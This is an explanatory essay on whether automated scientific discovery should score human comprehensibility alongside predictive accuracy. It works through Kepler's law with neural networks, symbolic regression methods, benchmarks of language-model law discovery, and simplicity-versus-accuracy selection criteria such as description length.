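# Human comprehensibility as an objective for automated science

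## What is the difference between predicting something and having a theory of it?

Automated science is the use of computer programs to do scientific work such as finding regularities in data, proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and proving theorems. Some programs do one of these jobs under close direction, while others run most of the research cycle. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves the name "AI scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment and revises them with some stated degree of autonomy. Any program for automated science needs an objective, which is the quantity its builders set it to increase. For a program that proposes candidate theories, the objective is the score used to rank them.

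People usually score automated science by its predictive accuracy, which they can measure easily and with little dispute. But a program can score very well with a result that nobody can understand. It is therefore an open question whether the score should also count comprehensibility, meaning whether suitably trained people can explain a result, say where it should fail, and use it on new problems. The answer depends a good deal on what a theory gives people that an accurate predictor does not.

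### The planets, predicted twice

Earth's mean distance from the Sun is 1 astronomical unit, and its period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, is 1 year. For Mars the figures are 1.524 units and 1.881 years, and for Jupiter they are 5.203 units and 11.86 years. Suppose a program receives a few of these pairs and has to predict the period of any planet from its distance.

It could fit a neural network, which is a function put together from many simple units. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, the weights, until its outputs match a set of examples, the training data. Take Mercury, Earth, Mars and Jupiter as the training data. A network of three units can fit all four exactly. With *a* for distance and *T* for period:

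T = 0.241 + 1.238·max(0, a − 0.387) + 0.443·max(0, a − 1) + 1.031·max(0, a − 1.524)

Each "max" term is one unit. It contributes nothing until the distance passes a threshold, and from there it rises in a straight line, so the whole function is a chain of straight segments running through the four planets. (Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, and training would not land on exactly these, but many of them use units of just this type.)

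The other way is the law Johannes Kepler published in 1619, that the square of the period equals the cube of the distance (T² = a³).

| Planet | Distance | Period | Role | Network | Kepler's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | training | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | held out | 0.657 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | training | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | training | 1.881 | 1.881 |
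| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | training | 11.86 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.5 | outside the range | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.0 | outside the range | 49.8 | 84.1 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.8 | outside the range | 79.3 | 164.9 |

The network has no error on the training data, which makes it slightly better than Kepler there. This is no achievement, because a list of the four pairs has no error either, yet it gives no answer for a fifth planet. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use such a look-up table as their extreme case of a model that fits all its data but predicts nothing.

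This is why modellers hold some data out of training and test the predictor on it. Here the held-out planet is Venus, and the network's prediction for its year is about 7% too long. But Venus lies between Mercury and Earth, so the network only has to interpolate between planets in its training data. With a hundred planets to train on, the gaps would be small and the network would pass easily.

Saturn, Uranus and Neptune lie outside the range of the training data, so the network has to extrapolate. Its predicted periods are 20% too short for Saturn and more than 50% too short for Neptune. Training on extra planets inside Jupiter's orbit would not fix this. It would bring the slope of the last segment closer to the true slope of the curve at Jupiter, but a straight line at that slope still puts Neptune's period at about 97 years instead of 165.

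The comparison is a little unfair to the network. Give it the logarithms of the same figures, join the points in the same way, and Neptune comes out at 164.7 years. On logarithmic scales Kepler's law is a straight line, and straight lines are what this network extends. But then somebody had to pick logarithms, and anyone who can say why they are the right choice is most of the way to the law. (Kepler had himself learned of logarithms, then a recent invention, before he found the pattern.)

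Gambhir and colleagues point out that a flexible model predicts new data well when its built-in biases, usually toward smooth curves, happen to suit those data. Many real datasets do suit them, which is why enormous networks can predict so well. But if nobody knows what the biases are, nobody can tell beforehand where the model will fail. In weather forecasting, for example, physics-based models still do better than AI on extreme events, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), because AI struggles with events that have no precedent in its training data.

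### What a person can do with the law

Better extrapolation would be reason enough to prefer Kepler's formula, but an accuracy score could also measure that if the test data were far enough outside the training range. The formula has other advantages that an accuracy score never measures.

A reader can check Kepler's third law by hand. For Mars, the cube of its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (1.524) is 3.540, and the square of its orbital period in years (1.881) is 3.538. For Jupiter, the two results are 140.9 and 140.7.

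A person can also notice a discrepancy and look for its source. Kepler's figure for Mercury's distance was 0.389, from which his law gives a period of 88.6 days, but his figure for the period was 87.77. Most of the error was in the distance, and the modern value of 0.387 removes the discrepancy. A network that fits every training point exactly would have fit the bad figure too, leaving no discrepancy to notice. Jupiter also departs slightly from the law, by a little over a tenth of one per cent, but better measurement does not remove that discrepancy.

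And then there is the further question of why the square of one thing should equal the cube of another. Isaac Newton answered it in 1687. For a circular orbit the derivation takes three lines. Keeping a planet of mass *m* on a circle of radius *a* takes a force of 4π²ma/T². Newton's law of gravitation supplies a force of GMm/a², where *M* is the Sun's mass and *G* a constant of nature. Set the two equal, cancel *m*, and rearrange:

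T² = (4π²/GM)·a³

So the cube comes from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the constant in front depends on the mass of the body in the middle. That is why the same rule holds for Jupiter's moons with a different constant, which Kepler noticed in 1621 but could not explain. Astronomers can rearrange the formula and use the moons' orbits to compare Jupiter's mass with the Sun's. The theory also explains most of the misfit. A planet pulls on the Sun as well, so the exact formula has M + m where the simple one has M, and Jupiter's mass is about a thousandth of the Sun's.

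The network is a predictor because it turns inputs into predicted outcomes, whether or not anyone can say why it works. Newton's mechanics is a theory because it is a stated account of how something works, which people can dispute and use to derive predictions. Kepler's law falls between the two. People can state it and dispute it, but it summarizes how the planets move without explaining what makes them move that way. Kepler did have an explanation, that magnetic fibres from the Sun pulled the planets round, which was comprehensible but false. Newton's theory also leaves something unexplained, since he declined to say what causes gravity.

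The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* uses Ptolemy's astronomy to distinguish prediction from theory. Ptolemy's followers placed the planets on circles that moved along other circles, and predicted their positions well for a thousand years. According to the essay, accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced that system, but one law now covered orbits, falling apples and tides. The claim about accuracy is too strong if it includes Kepler, who gave up circles because they didn't fit Tycho Brahe's precise observations of Mars. The essay is right that Newton's law covered more phenomena, an advantage that a test of planetary positions alone would have missed.

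### Reading a model and explaining it

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, two terms that physicists often use interchangeably. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, meaning whether a person can see what its parts compute and roughly how the output follows from the input. Newton's law, for example, would be just as interpretable if *G* had some other value, since its form would be the same. Explainability concerns a model's scientific content, meaning whether a person can connect the model's parts with what the field already knows.

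The three-unit network above is interpretable, because anyone can read off where it bends, but it is not explainable. It bends at 1 and 1.524 only because the data included Earth and Mars at those distances, and nothing about gravity changes there. Many respectable scientific models are similar. For example, astrophysicists use formulas to describe how the density of dark matter varies within a galaxy's halo. They can interpret every parameter, but they cannot say why the curves have the shape they do. Gambhir and colleagues think that people generally cannot explain a model without being able to interpret any of it, since an explanation has to be about some part or behaviour that somebody has first identified.

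By these definitions, explainability depends on the state of knowledge as well as on the model. Kepler's law was interpretable from the start but became explainable only 68 years later, though the law itself had not changed. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a genuine discovery must be highly interpretable and highly explainable. Read strictly, that claim would mean Kepler's law was not a genuine discovery until Newton explained it. The claim seems right if it only requires that people be able to compare a new result with what they already believe.

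In their own example, a program studies gravitational data and returns Newton's formula for the energy of an orbiting body, plus a small extra term that falls off with the cube of the distance. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the program's preference for simple formulas, trust the program less, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. The last would be correct, since general relativity has a term of that form. Only someone who can read the formula can weigh these explanations. Comprehensibility, as an objective, includes both being readable and connecting to other knowledge, because a person who can read a formula but can't connect it with anything else will have trouble saying where it should fail.

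### From BACON to AlphaFold

The design of the first programs for scientific discovery more or less guaranteed that people could read their results. In the 1970s, Langley's *BACON* described a program that looked for simple laws in tables of measurements. If a quantity stayed constant, the program proposed that as a law. If one quantity rose while another fell, it defined their product as a new quantity and examined that. King lists constant ratios among the patterns the BACON programs sought.

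Rules like these reach Kepler's law in three steps. For Earth, Mars and Jupiter, distance and period rise together, so the first step divides distance by period, giving 1, 0.810 and 0.439. This ratio falls as distance rises, so the second step multiplies the ratio by distance, giving 1, 1.235 and 2.283. This product rises as the ratio falls, so the third step multiplies the product by the ratio, giving 1, 1.000 and 1.001. The result, the cube of the distance over the square of the period, is nearly constant.

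The first version of BACON could not cope with noise in its data, and Langley had to supply the basic quantities by hand. A later version did better, and *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that it found forms of Kepler's third law and of the ideal gas law. BACON's descendants are known as symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data without fixing the formula's form in advance.

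Meanwhile, other researchers gave up on stating laws. King traces their approach through the statistical biology of the 1990s to deep neural networks, which often predict accurately without any explicit theory. Protein research shows the change. In 1990, King and a colleague published machine-made rules, comprehensible to people, for predicting a protein's local folds from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network, has since predicted the full structures of more than 200 million proteins without producing explicit rules. Gambhir and colleagues point out that there is some explanation behind its predictions, because its designers built in the biological fact that parts of a protein that lie close together have correlated histories of mutation. But they still class it as extremely difficult to interpret.

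### What to score

AlphaFold is also the best argument that prediction may be enough. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) says people seem justified in believing its next prediction given its record, and treats its contribution to understanding as a separate question. Some physicists are content to put prediction ahead of understanding. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, quotes the theorist David Sutherland, who would "certainly" put reproducibility ahead of interpretability. On this view, people can trust a model that behaves well across datasets and conditions without following every step inside it.

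Others think something is lost when people don't learn from what a machine finds. Mario Krenn's group uses programs to design physics experiments. Laboratories have since built some of these designs, which the group says no human physicist could have found. Krenn and Champion (2026) argue that such a design must contain ideas people could learn from, but extracting them can be extremely hard.

Whoever writes the objective has to choose whether to score predictive error alone or to add some measure of whether people can understand the result. In the planets example, a program might have plenty of training data from inside Jupiter's orbit and a held-out test from the same region. A large network and Kepler's law would then predict almost equally well, and a score based on error alone would give no reason to prefer the law. Even a slight weight on comprehensibility would be enough to favour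 the law. The choice is harder when the readable candidate predicts worse, because somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an answer people can understand.

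## How does a program search data for a formula?

A score can favour Kepler's law only if the program first generates it. BACON did so with a few hand-written rules about ratios and products. Modern symbolic regression programs search much more widely. The user supplies variables, constants, operators and the rules for combining them (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). The program then looks for combinations that fit the data.

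### Formulas as trees

Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. Kepler's law says that the period is the distance to the power 1.5, which is the same as a × √a:

```
    ×
   / \
  a   √
      |
      a
```

The program evaluates the tree from the tips upward. For Mars, it takes the square root of 1.524, which is 1.2345, and multiplies that by 1.524 to get 1.881 years.

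Trees are convenient because every branch is itself a formula. A program can replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula. Random edits to a string of symbols would mostly produce nonsense like "a × ) +".

### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the 1990s, keeps a population of trees and changes it over many rounds. In each round the program fits the constants in every tree, scores the trees against the data, and discards some of the worst. It replaces them using mutation, which randomly changes one tree, and crossover, which copies a branch of one tree into another.

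This example uses the same four training planets (Mercury, Earth, Mars and Jupiter). The building blocks are the distance *a*, constants, the four arithmetic operations and the square root. A real run would start from hundreds or thousands of random trees, but four trees are enough to show the steps. Each tree's score is its average percentage error in the period.

| Random formula | After fitting the constant | Average error |
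|---|---|---|
| a + 2 | a − 0.146 | 25% |
| a × 2 | a × 1 | 34% |
| √a + 2 | √a − 0.381 | 44% |
| 2 ÷ a | 0.093 ÷ a | 72% |

The program fits a constant by adjusting the number until the error stops falling, without changing the tree. Selection then removes the last formula. To replace it, the program might mutate a − 0.146 by substituting a × a for *a*. Refitting the constant gives a × a + 0.091, with an error of 42%. This mutation increased the error, as most mutations do.

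Next, the program performs a crossover. It replaces the constant in a × 1 with the branch √a from the third formula. The new tree, a × √a, has an average error of 0.05% and no constants left to fit.

A real run would try a great many useless crossovers before finding that one. The winning branch, √a, came from a poor formula, √a − 0.381, and a program that kept only the best formula after the first round would have discarded it. This is why the program keeps a varied population.

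The search also succeeded because somebody had included the square root among the building blocks. No formula made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division alone equals a to the power 1.5, so without the root the program could only have approximated the law with longer and longer expressions. But adding every function one can think of slows the search and lets in more complicated formulas that fit the noise. Bartlett and colleagues advise choosing the blocks from knowledge of the system under study.

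### Picking terms from a library

Another approach does without trees. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, in 2016. It is meant for systems that change over time. The user measures the state *x* at many moments, estimates its rate of change, and writes down a library of candidate terms θ₁, θ₂ and so on. SINDy assumes that

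dx/dt = ξ₁θ₁(x) + ξ₂θ₂(x) + … + ξₚθₚ(x)

where most of the coefficients ξ are zero, because laws of motion tend to have few terms. The program finds the others with a simple loop:

1. Fit all the coefficients at once by least squares.
2. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero.
3. Refit the terms that remain, and repeat until no more drop out.

The same loop can be applied to the planets, with the period in place of the rate of change. Suppose the library holds a, a² and a³, and the threshold is 0.05. The first fit is T = 0.435a + 0.598a² − 0.047a³. The cubic coefficient is smaller in size than the threshold, so the loop drops that term and refits the other two, which gives T = 0.745a + 0.295a². This formula is short and readable, and it gives Jupiter's period to within 0.05%, but it gives Neptune's as 289 years instead of 165.

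Now add a to the power 1.5 to the library. The first fit gives that term a coefficient of 0.996 and gives each of the others less than 0.01, so the threshold removes them, and the refit leaves T = 0.999a^1.5. The loop works very well, then, if the user has already thought of the right term. (It also depends on the units. Measuring distance in kilometres would change the size of every coefficient, and different terms could fall below the same threshold.)

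SINDy is fast because each round is a single linear fit. Brunton and his co-authors used it to recover the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model of convection, from simulated data. Their library contained all products of the variables up to a certain degree, which included every term needed for those equations.

### Trying everything

A program can search for short formulas by trying every one instead of sampling at random. With one variable, the square root, the four arithmetic operations and no constants, only 20 expression trees have four nodes or fewer. Two of them, a × √a and √a × a, express Kepler's third law.

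Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira built a method called Exhaustive Symbolic Regression on this idea. It generates every tree up to a chosen size, merges the duplicates, fits the constants in each remaining formula and ranks them all. They applied it to measurements of how fast the universe has expanded. About 40 of the 5.2 million trial functions described the data more concisely than the Friedmann equation, the standard theory's formula. A genetic program could have returned any one of the 40, and its users would not have known about the others.

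But the number of trees grows exponentially with their size. The same building blocks give about 83,000 trees of up to ten nodes. With ten variables instead of one, they give about 4 billion, and each extra node multiplies the count several times over.

A cleverer method might avoid checking most of the candidate formulas. But in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022), Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression, the problem of finding a formula that fits data, is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method that handles all cases of such a problem, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most experts believe.

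A puzzle about sums shows why finding the best formula is hard. Given the numbers 6, 10 and 15, can you reach 29 by adding them, using each as often as you like? You can't, though you can reach 30 and 31. The same puzzle can be written as a dataset with one row, where three variables have the values 6, 10 and 15 and the outcome is 29. If formulas can use only addition, one with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding the best formula would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are known to be NP-hard when they involve many large numbers.

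The proof concerns the worst case, and nature's laws may well be easier to find. Finding Kepler's law took at most 20 tries. But for larger problems, people have to use methods that can miss the best formula, so a failed search is weak evidence that no short formula exists.

### What the programs found, and what people gave them

The program Eureqa made symbolic regression famous. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recorded the motion of oscillators on an air track, a pendulum and a double pendulum, then used a genetic program to search for quantities that stay constant as each system moves.

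The difficulty is that plenty of formulas stay constant for no interesting reason. For any angle θ, for example, sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each candidate on whether it predicted how one variable changes relative to another. If *f* is a conserved quantity of a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, then

dω/dθ = −(∂f/∂θ) ÷ (∂f/∂ω)

The left-hand side of the equation comes from the recordings. The pendulum's energy passes the test, but the trivial formula fails because both of its derivatives are zero. The program found energy laws, including one for the double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that it had done this "without any prior knowledge about physics".

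Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer disputed this in a 2012 comment on the paper. They argued that the search's score had physics built into it, namely Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, which describe in general how mechanical systems move. The test above doesn't single out energy by itself, because the square or exponential of a conserved quantity is also conserved and also passes. The results also depended on which variables Schmidt and Lipson supplied. The program found energy laws when given velocities and equations of motion when given accelerations.

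The criticism undermines the claim that the formulas came from the data alone, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also applies to the planets example, because someone chose to measure distance from the Sun and to allow square roots.

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark built physical knowledge into their program. *AI Feynman* (2020) looks for properties that formulas in physics usually have, and uses them to break one large search into smaller ones. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, has nine inputs, counting *G* along with two masses and six coordinates. The program first uses the units to reduce these to six. It then trains a neural network on the data and uses it to test for symmetries. If moving both bodies by the same amount leaves the force unchanged, only the difference between their coordinates matters, so the program can remove another input. When a formula splits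 into factors, the program solves for each one separately. It recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa recovered 71. On a harder set of 20, AI Feynman raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

Those laws were already in textbooks, but scientists have also found new formulas, often with PySR, a free genetic programming package by Miles Cranmer. Digvijay Wadekar and colleagues (2023) used it on simulated clusters of galaxies. Astronomers estimate a cluster's mass from the faint mark that its hot gas leaves on the cosmic microwave background. PySR found that multiplying the usual estimate by (1 − A·c), where *c* measures how concentrated the gas is and *A* is a constant, reduces the scatter by 20 to 30% for large clusters. The researchers explained that this works because the cores of clusters vary more than their outskirts,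 and the new factor gives the core less weight. The discovery is modest, but an astronomer can read the formula, explain it and guess where it would fail.

### Language models as proposers

A genetic program treats *a* as a column of numbers, while a language model can use the fact that *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun. In a method called LLM-SR, the model writes a candidate equation as a short Python function with blanks for the constants. An ordinary optimizer fills in the blanks, the program scores the result, and the better functions go into the next prompt for the model to improve. The model's rewriting replaces random mutation and crossover.

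The same loop can evolve programs that aren't formulas. Google DeepMind presented FunSearch in 2023 and used it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. It returned a short program that builds the set, and people can learn more from that program than from a list of points. On a closely related problem, the researchers read the evolved code and noticed a symmetry they hadn't specified. When they restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry, it found better ones.

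AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, evolves much larger pieces of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

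This kind of search has also found scaling laws, the empirical formulas AI developers use to predict how a model's performance will change with its size and training data. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an evolutionary agent whose formulas extrapolated more accurately than the human-made ones on every task tested.

### Laws that no model could have memorized

A language model that is told the data concern planets can return Kepler's law without using the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw signs of such recall on the Feynman equations, where the error dropped abruptly in the first few attempts. Their benchmark, *LLM-SRBench*, contains 239 problems that are harder to recall. Of these, 111 are textbook laws solved for a different variable, much as Kepler's law could be solved for a planet's distance instead of its period. The other 128 add an invented but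 plausible term to a known equation. A formula counts as correct only if it has the same form as the hidden law, though its constants may differ.

The best method recovered 31.5% of the rewritten laws. On the invented laws, the best scores ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. The language models used were small and are now old, but the invented laws have stayed difficult for this kind of method. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit percentages on them for the methods it compares.

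Agents that run their own experiments do better. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters the expression trees of 12 laws of physics, for example by changing the exponent in the law of gravity, to produce 108 laws that appear in no textbook. The agent chooses the inputs of each experiment. In the easier tasks it observes the law's output directly. In the harder ones the law is part of a larger system, so the agent might see an orbit and have to infer the force from it. OpenAI's GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws overall and 40.3% in the hardest setting, where most other models stayed below 6%.

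NewtonBench also tested a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, with noise added to the measurements. As the noise grew, the model recovered fewer of the laws, but the predictive error of its answers stayed fairly stable, so a score based on that error would have missed most of the decline.

Newer light models are catching up. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on NewtonBench, where they scored between 37.7% and 66.5%. When each model had to keep a running record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against them, the range rose to between 53.0% and 72.1%. For one model, a quarter of the runs without the record contained claims that the agent's own data didn't support.

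In these tests the agent knows which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) withholds some of that information. It simulates 22 worlds with strange physics, some with invisible particles or extra dimensions. To pass, an agent has to predict the motion of new particles and also explain the physics in words. Another model grades the explanation against an expert's rubric. Given five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of them and GPT-5.5 passed 36%. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately, but it tended to settle on a law early and then refine its numbers. Yu and colleagues also found, on the same worlds, that predictions could improve without better explanations. Their record-keeping cut the prediction error of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash tenfold, while its explanation score slipped from 0.54 to 0.51.

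Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, drew 118 problems from current research and ran two tests on each. In one, the model queries a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with new terms added. GPT-6 recovered 42% of these laws in full, compared with an average of 12 to 13% across 14 models. Memory helped models recover only the published part of a law. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the published formula but none found the added terms.

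Their other test uses real data and scores a formula separately for fit and for scientific validity, meaning whether it is consistent with what the field knows about the problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One formula fitted nuclear data well but included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

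Harsher tests of fit than those might force a program to find the right structure. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) comes close to trying this. Its agents investigate 80 simulated systems without being told how many hidden variables there are. They are scored only on how well they predict each system's behavior under conditions far outside the normal range, under new interventions and over much longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. On the 64 systems without built-in randomness, they solved 39 and 31, while older symbolic and neural methods together solved 14.

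Harsh tests do catch bad formulas. In one case, an agent revised its model of an ecosystem and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but the revised model failed completely on a hidden test. But of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. Many of these differences may be harmless, because different formulas can behave almost identically. Still, a biologist told that an ecosystem has one hidden resource when it has two has learned something false, however good the predictions are.

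*EurekaBench* (2026) compares agents with human scientists on problems from real research, such as how ice shelves flow. The strongest agents predict about as well as the scientists, but people can draw far fewer scientific insights from the mechanisms the agents propose. *EurekaBench* attributes this to a fixation on predictive accuracy.

Part of the trouble comes after the search, when the program chooses among the laws it has found. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, groups of five laws that it had produced in separate runs and had it choose the best in each group. In 60% of the groups, another law was at least as good as the chosen one on both fit and validity and better on one of them.

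## How can one objective weigh simplicity against accuracy?

A search usually ends with many candidate formulas, so it needs a rule for selecting one. Choosing the lowest error is a bad rule, because a long enough formula can fit anything. The standard example, given by Desmond (2025) in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, is a polynomial with as many constants as data points, which can pass through every point exactly. Most symbolic regression programs therefore also reward parsimony, the use of few terms, constants or operators. They trade it against accuracy in different ways, and the choice of method can change which formula is selected.

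### Three formulas for four measurements

Suppose a careless observer times the four inner planets, with typical errors of 0.05 years, or 18 days. (Even Earth's own year comes out 18 days too long.) One candidate formula is T = a, which is too simple. Another is Kepler's law, T = a√a. The last is a cubic polynomial that passes through all four points:

T = 0.755 − 2.761a + 4.529a² − 1.474a³

| Planet | Distance | Measured period | T = a | Kepler's law | Cubic |
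|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.28 | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.28 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.57 | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.57 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.85 | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.85 |
| **Mean squared error** | | | 0.0359 | 0.0018 | 0 |
| **Nodes in the tree** | | | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The number of nodes in the expression tree is the most common measure of complexity. The cubic fits these data perfectly but gives Jupiter an orbital period of minus 99 years.

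### Penalties and caps

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the error:

score = mean squared error + λ × number of nodes

The lowest score wins. The user chooses the penalty weight λ, and with it the winner:

| λ | T = a | Kepler's law | Cubic | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0360 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 | Cubic |
| 0.001 | 0.0369 | 0.0058 | 0.0130 | Kepler's law |
| 0.02 | 0.0559 | 0.0818 | 0.2600 | T = a |

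Kepler's law scores best for any λ between about 0.0002 and 0.011, but the method gives the user no reason to choose a value in that range. The right range also depends on the units. If the observer records periods in days, the squared errors grow by a factor of about 133,000, and the cubic scores best at λ = 0.001. The score doesn't reflect how much evidence there is, either. Mean squared error doesn't grow with the number of observations, so at λ = 0.02 the formula T = a would still score best after a million measurements.

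A cruder method is to cap the size of the formula. The program rejects every formula above the cap and takes the most accurate of the rest. Here it picks Kepler's law under any cap from 4 to 12 nodes, and the cubic under any higher cap. PySR offers both a cap and a penalty, and its *API Reference* gives defaults of 30 for the cap and zero for the penalty weight.

### The Pareto front

A program can postpone choosing a weight by keeping the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and simplicity. All three formulas for the planets are on the front if they are the only candidates. Choosing among them still requires a weight, and Desmond points out that the front doesn't specify how much accuracy an extra node must add to be worth including.

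PySR's answer is to look for the point where accuracy improves fastest. It compares each formula on the front with the next simpler one and computes

score = −(change in log error) ÷ (change in complexity)

In an example from PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, a constant has an error of 42.35 at complexity 1, and the square of one variable has an error of 3.437 at complexity 3. The second formula scores log(42.35 ÷ 3.437) ÷ 2, or 1.26. By default, PySR picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest.

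For the planets, Kepler's law scores 1.0. The cubic scores infinity because its error is zero, which also means the 1.5 rule excludes the other two. The test is unfair because nobody should fit four constants to four points. If the observer timed each planet ten times, the cubic could no longer pass through every measurement. It would score about 0.01, while Kepler's law would still score about 1.

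The rule has a worse problem at the other end of the front, where there is no simpler formula to compare the simplest one with. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) ran PySR with its default settings on data that were the number 31 plus random noise, using between 10 and 1,000 data points and four levels of noise. PySR returned something more complicated than a constant every time, so it found a relationship where there was none.

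### Description length

The minimum description length principle measures simplicity and accuracy in the same unit, the length of a message. Suppose you want to send the measured periods to somebody who already knows the distances. You could send a formula, followed by the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual measurements. A more accurate formula needs smaller corrections but may take longer to state. Under this principle, the best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

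Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, derived the length of that message for use in their exhaustive search:

L = −log ℒ(θ̂) + k log n + Σ log cⱼ − (p/2) log 3 + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

- **−log ℒ(θ̂)** is the cost of the corrections. The likelihood ℒ is the probability that the formula assigns to the data when its constants θ have their best-fitting values θ̂. If the errors follow a bell curve of width σ, this term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus an amount that is the same for every formula and can be dropped.
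- **k log n** is the cost of the structure. The tree has *k* nodes, and each holds one of the *n* different symbols that the formula uses.
- **Σ log cⱼ** covers whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2a when it started from a + a.
- **The remaining terms** are the cost of the *p* fitted constants. A constant takes more digits to state if it is large, or if a small change in it spoils the fit. The Fisher information Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens as constant *i* moves away from its best value.

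The cubic's first constant, 0.755, shows how this works. Its Fisher information is the number of observations divided by σ², or 4 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600. The best step for rounding a constant is √(12/I), which is 0.087 here, and finer digits would lengthen the message by more than they improved the fit. The constant is about 9 of these steps, which takes 2.2 nats to state, and its sign takes another 0.7. (The odd-looking log 3 is what remains of the sign and the 12 after Bartlett and his co-authors collected the terms.)

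| Cost in nats | T = a | Kepler's law | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 28.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Structure | 0 | 4.4 | 18.0 |
| Whole numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted constants | 0 | 0 | 16.1 |
| **Total** | **28.7** | **5.8** | **34.1** |

Kepler's law wins easily, and nobody had to choose a λ.

With a worse instrument that makes every measurement error four times as large, the typical error is 0.2 years, and the totals become 2.2 for T = a, 5.8 for Kepler's law and 34.1 for the refitted cubic. T = a now has the best total because its own error is small compared with the noise.

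More observations reverse this. Each further round of four measurements adds, on average, 2.0 nats more to the corrections for T = a than to those for Kepler's law. The structure of Kepler's law adds its 4.4 nats only once, so after three rounds Kepler's law has the lower total on average.

### A prior over formulas

Bayesian statistics leads to almost the same score. Before seeing the data *D*, the user gives each formula *f* a prior probability P(f). Bayes' theorem then says

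P(f | D) ∝ P(f) × ∫ P(D | θ, f) P(θ | f) dθ

where the integral is the probability of the data averaged over all the values that the constants might have. Desmond shows that description length is approximately the negative logarithm of this product, for one particular prior. In that prior, a formula with *k* nodes and *n* different symbols has a weight of 1/nᵏ (less if it contains whole numbers). Kepler's law therefore starts at odds of 81 to 1 against, compared with T = a. The careless observer's data are easily good enough to overturn those odds. With the worse instrument they aren't, and T = a finishes about 36 to 1 ahead.

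Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use a simpler approximation for *N* observations:

L = −log ℒ(θ̂) + ((p + 1)/2) log N − log P(f)

The extra 1 is for the noise level, which the program also has to estimate. The prior depends on how often each operator appears in a collection of existing formulas.

They argue that the middle term follows from the averaging rather than being another arbitrary penalty. A formula with many constants may fit well at one setting of those constants, but it fits badly at nearly all the others, and the average includes those too. With 100 observations, an extra constant has to improve the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats to justify including it, and with 1,000 observations by 3.5.

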